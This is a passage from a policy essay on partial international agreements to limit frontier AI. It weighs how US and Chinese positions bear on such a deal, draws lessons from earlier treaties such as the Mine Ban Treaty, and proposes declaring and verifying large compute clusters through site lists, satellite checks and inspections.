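China's position is harder to predict. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from a Geneva research centre, says the major powers are beginning to agree on the most catastrophic risks. But Nautilus points out that the US and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* adds that the incentive to sign may be sensitive to the gap between the leading state and the next. A middle-power coalition has little influence over that gap.

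The sides also disagree about how much frontier training depends on member states. Forethought expects that American companies will probably develop superintelligence in American data centres. In that case, rules for cloud computing in member states would cover few of the training runs that matter most. They would cover more if developers kept renting large clusters abroad, as Chinese companies do now. Members' influence over chip supplies and markets has little effect on what outside developers do with chips they already own.

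### Do weak agreements get stronger?

Supporters expect a modest agreement to grow, while opponents fear that governments will settle for it. History contains examples of both:

| Agreement | Major states outside at first | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention on civil aviation, 1944 | Soviet Union | It joined in 1970 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | China and France | Both joined in 1992 |
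| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | United States, which signed but never ratified | Canada withdrew; Japan and Russia took no targets for the second period |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | United States, Russia and China | All three stayed out; five European members decided in 2025 to leave |

In the two cases where the absent states eventually joined, the United States had been a member from the start. The absent states also took more than twenty years to join, which is far too long for an industry whose largest sites double in capacity every seven months. The Mine Ban Treaty is closer to an AI agreement without either superpower. Bower (2017) used case studies of that treaty in *Norms Without the Great Powers* and concluded that such a treaty can change behaviour even among powerful states that refuse to join.

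That finding is encouraging, but the American record is mixed. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot fully explain its restraint. In November 2024, the United States approved supplying these mines to Ukraine, which was a treaty member. Five members also left the treaty while Russia was at war with Ukraine, which suggests that states show less restraint when they feel threatened by a rival outside the agreement. An AI coalition could face the same problem if its members begin to see frontier AI as vital to their defence.

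Four cases cannot settle the question, but they suggest that a weak start does not by itself cause an agreement to grow stronger or to fail. Members of an AI agreement would be unwise to count on the superpowers joining later, so they should choose duties that are worth having even if neither superpower ever joins.

### How to make a partial agreement informative

Members could start by declaring only the location, chip count and power capacity of every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the training compute of the largest run on each. Such a cluster draws roughly 14 MW, which is large enough for satellite images to help check the declarations. Smaller clusters could wait until members had learned to check the large ones.

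The list should name each site and give its coordinates. A national total of 200,000 chips is hard to verify, but anyone with satellite images can check whether a named building looks consistent with its declared power. Governments will want to leave out military sites, but they could at least declare how many sites they have withheld, so that other members know the list is incomplete.

Every member should also have the right to question a report and get a prompt answer. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a government must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days. If the answer is inadequate, the draft provides for challenge inspections within 24 hours, but every member of the executive council must approve them. A small coalition should not require unanimous approval, since one government could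 block an inspection to protect a friendly state that is cheating.

Even a strong right to inspect may go unused. Scher notes that no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments may hesitate because a request amounts to a public accusation. Routine checks avoid this problem. The secretariat could draw two sites at random every quarter and ask for their records. Members could also place permanent auditors at the largest sites, as the American nuclear regulator has done at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

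When a member's figure differs from analysts' estimate, the secretariat should publish both. Suppose a member declares 50 MW for a site and analysts estimate 100 MW from its cooling equipment. Epoch's usual margin of error is a factor of 1.4, so the true figure is probably between about 71 and 140 MW, and the declaration is too low to dismiss as a measurement error. The secretariat could publish the member's explanation alongside the two figures and note whether anyone has visited the site, so that readers can see which figures have been checked and which are only claims.

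Outside states should be able to take part without joining, much as China does on the Mekong. The United States or China might submit the standard form for a single data centre or send engineers to a joint inspection. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes proposals for a joint research laboratory as an incentive to sign. A coalition could open some of that work to non-members too. If an outside government declared even one site, members could compare its figures with their own satellite estimate to learn how accurate their methods are in a country they cannot inspect.
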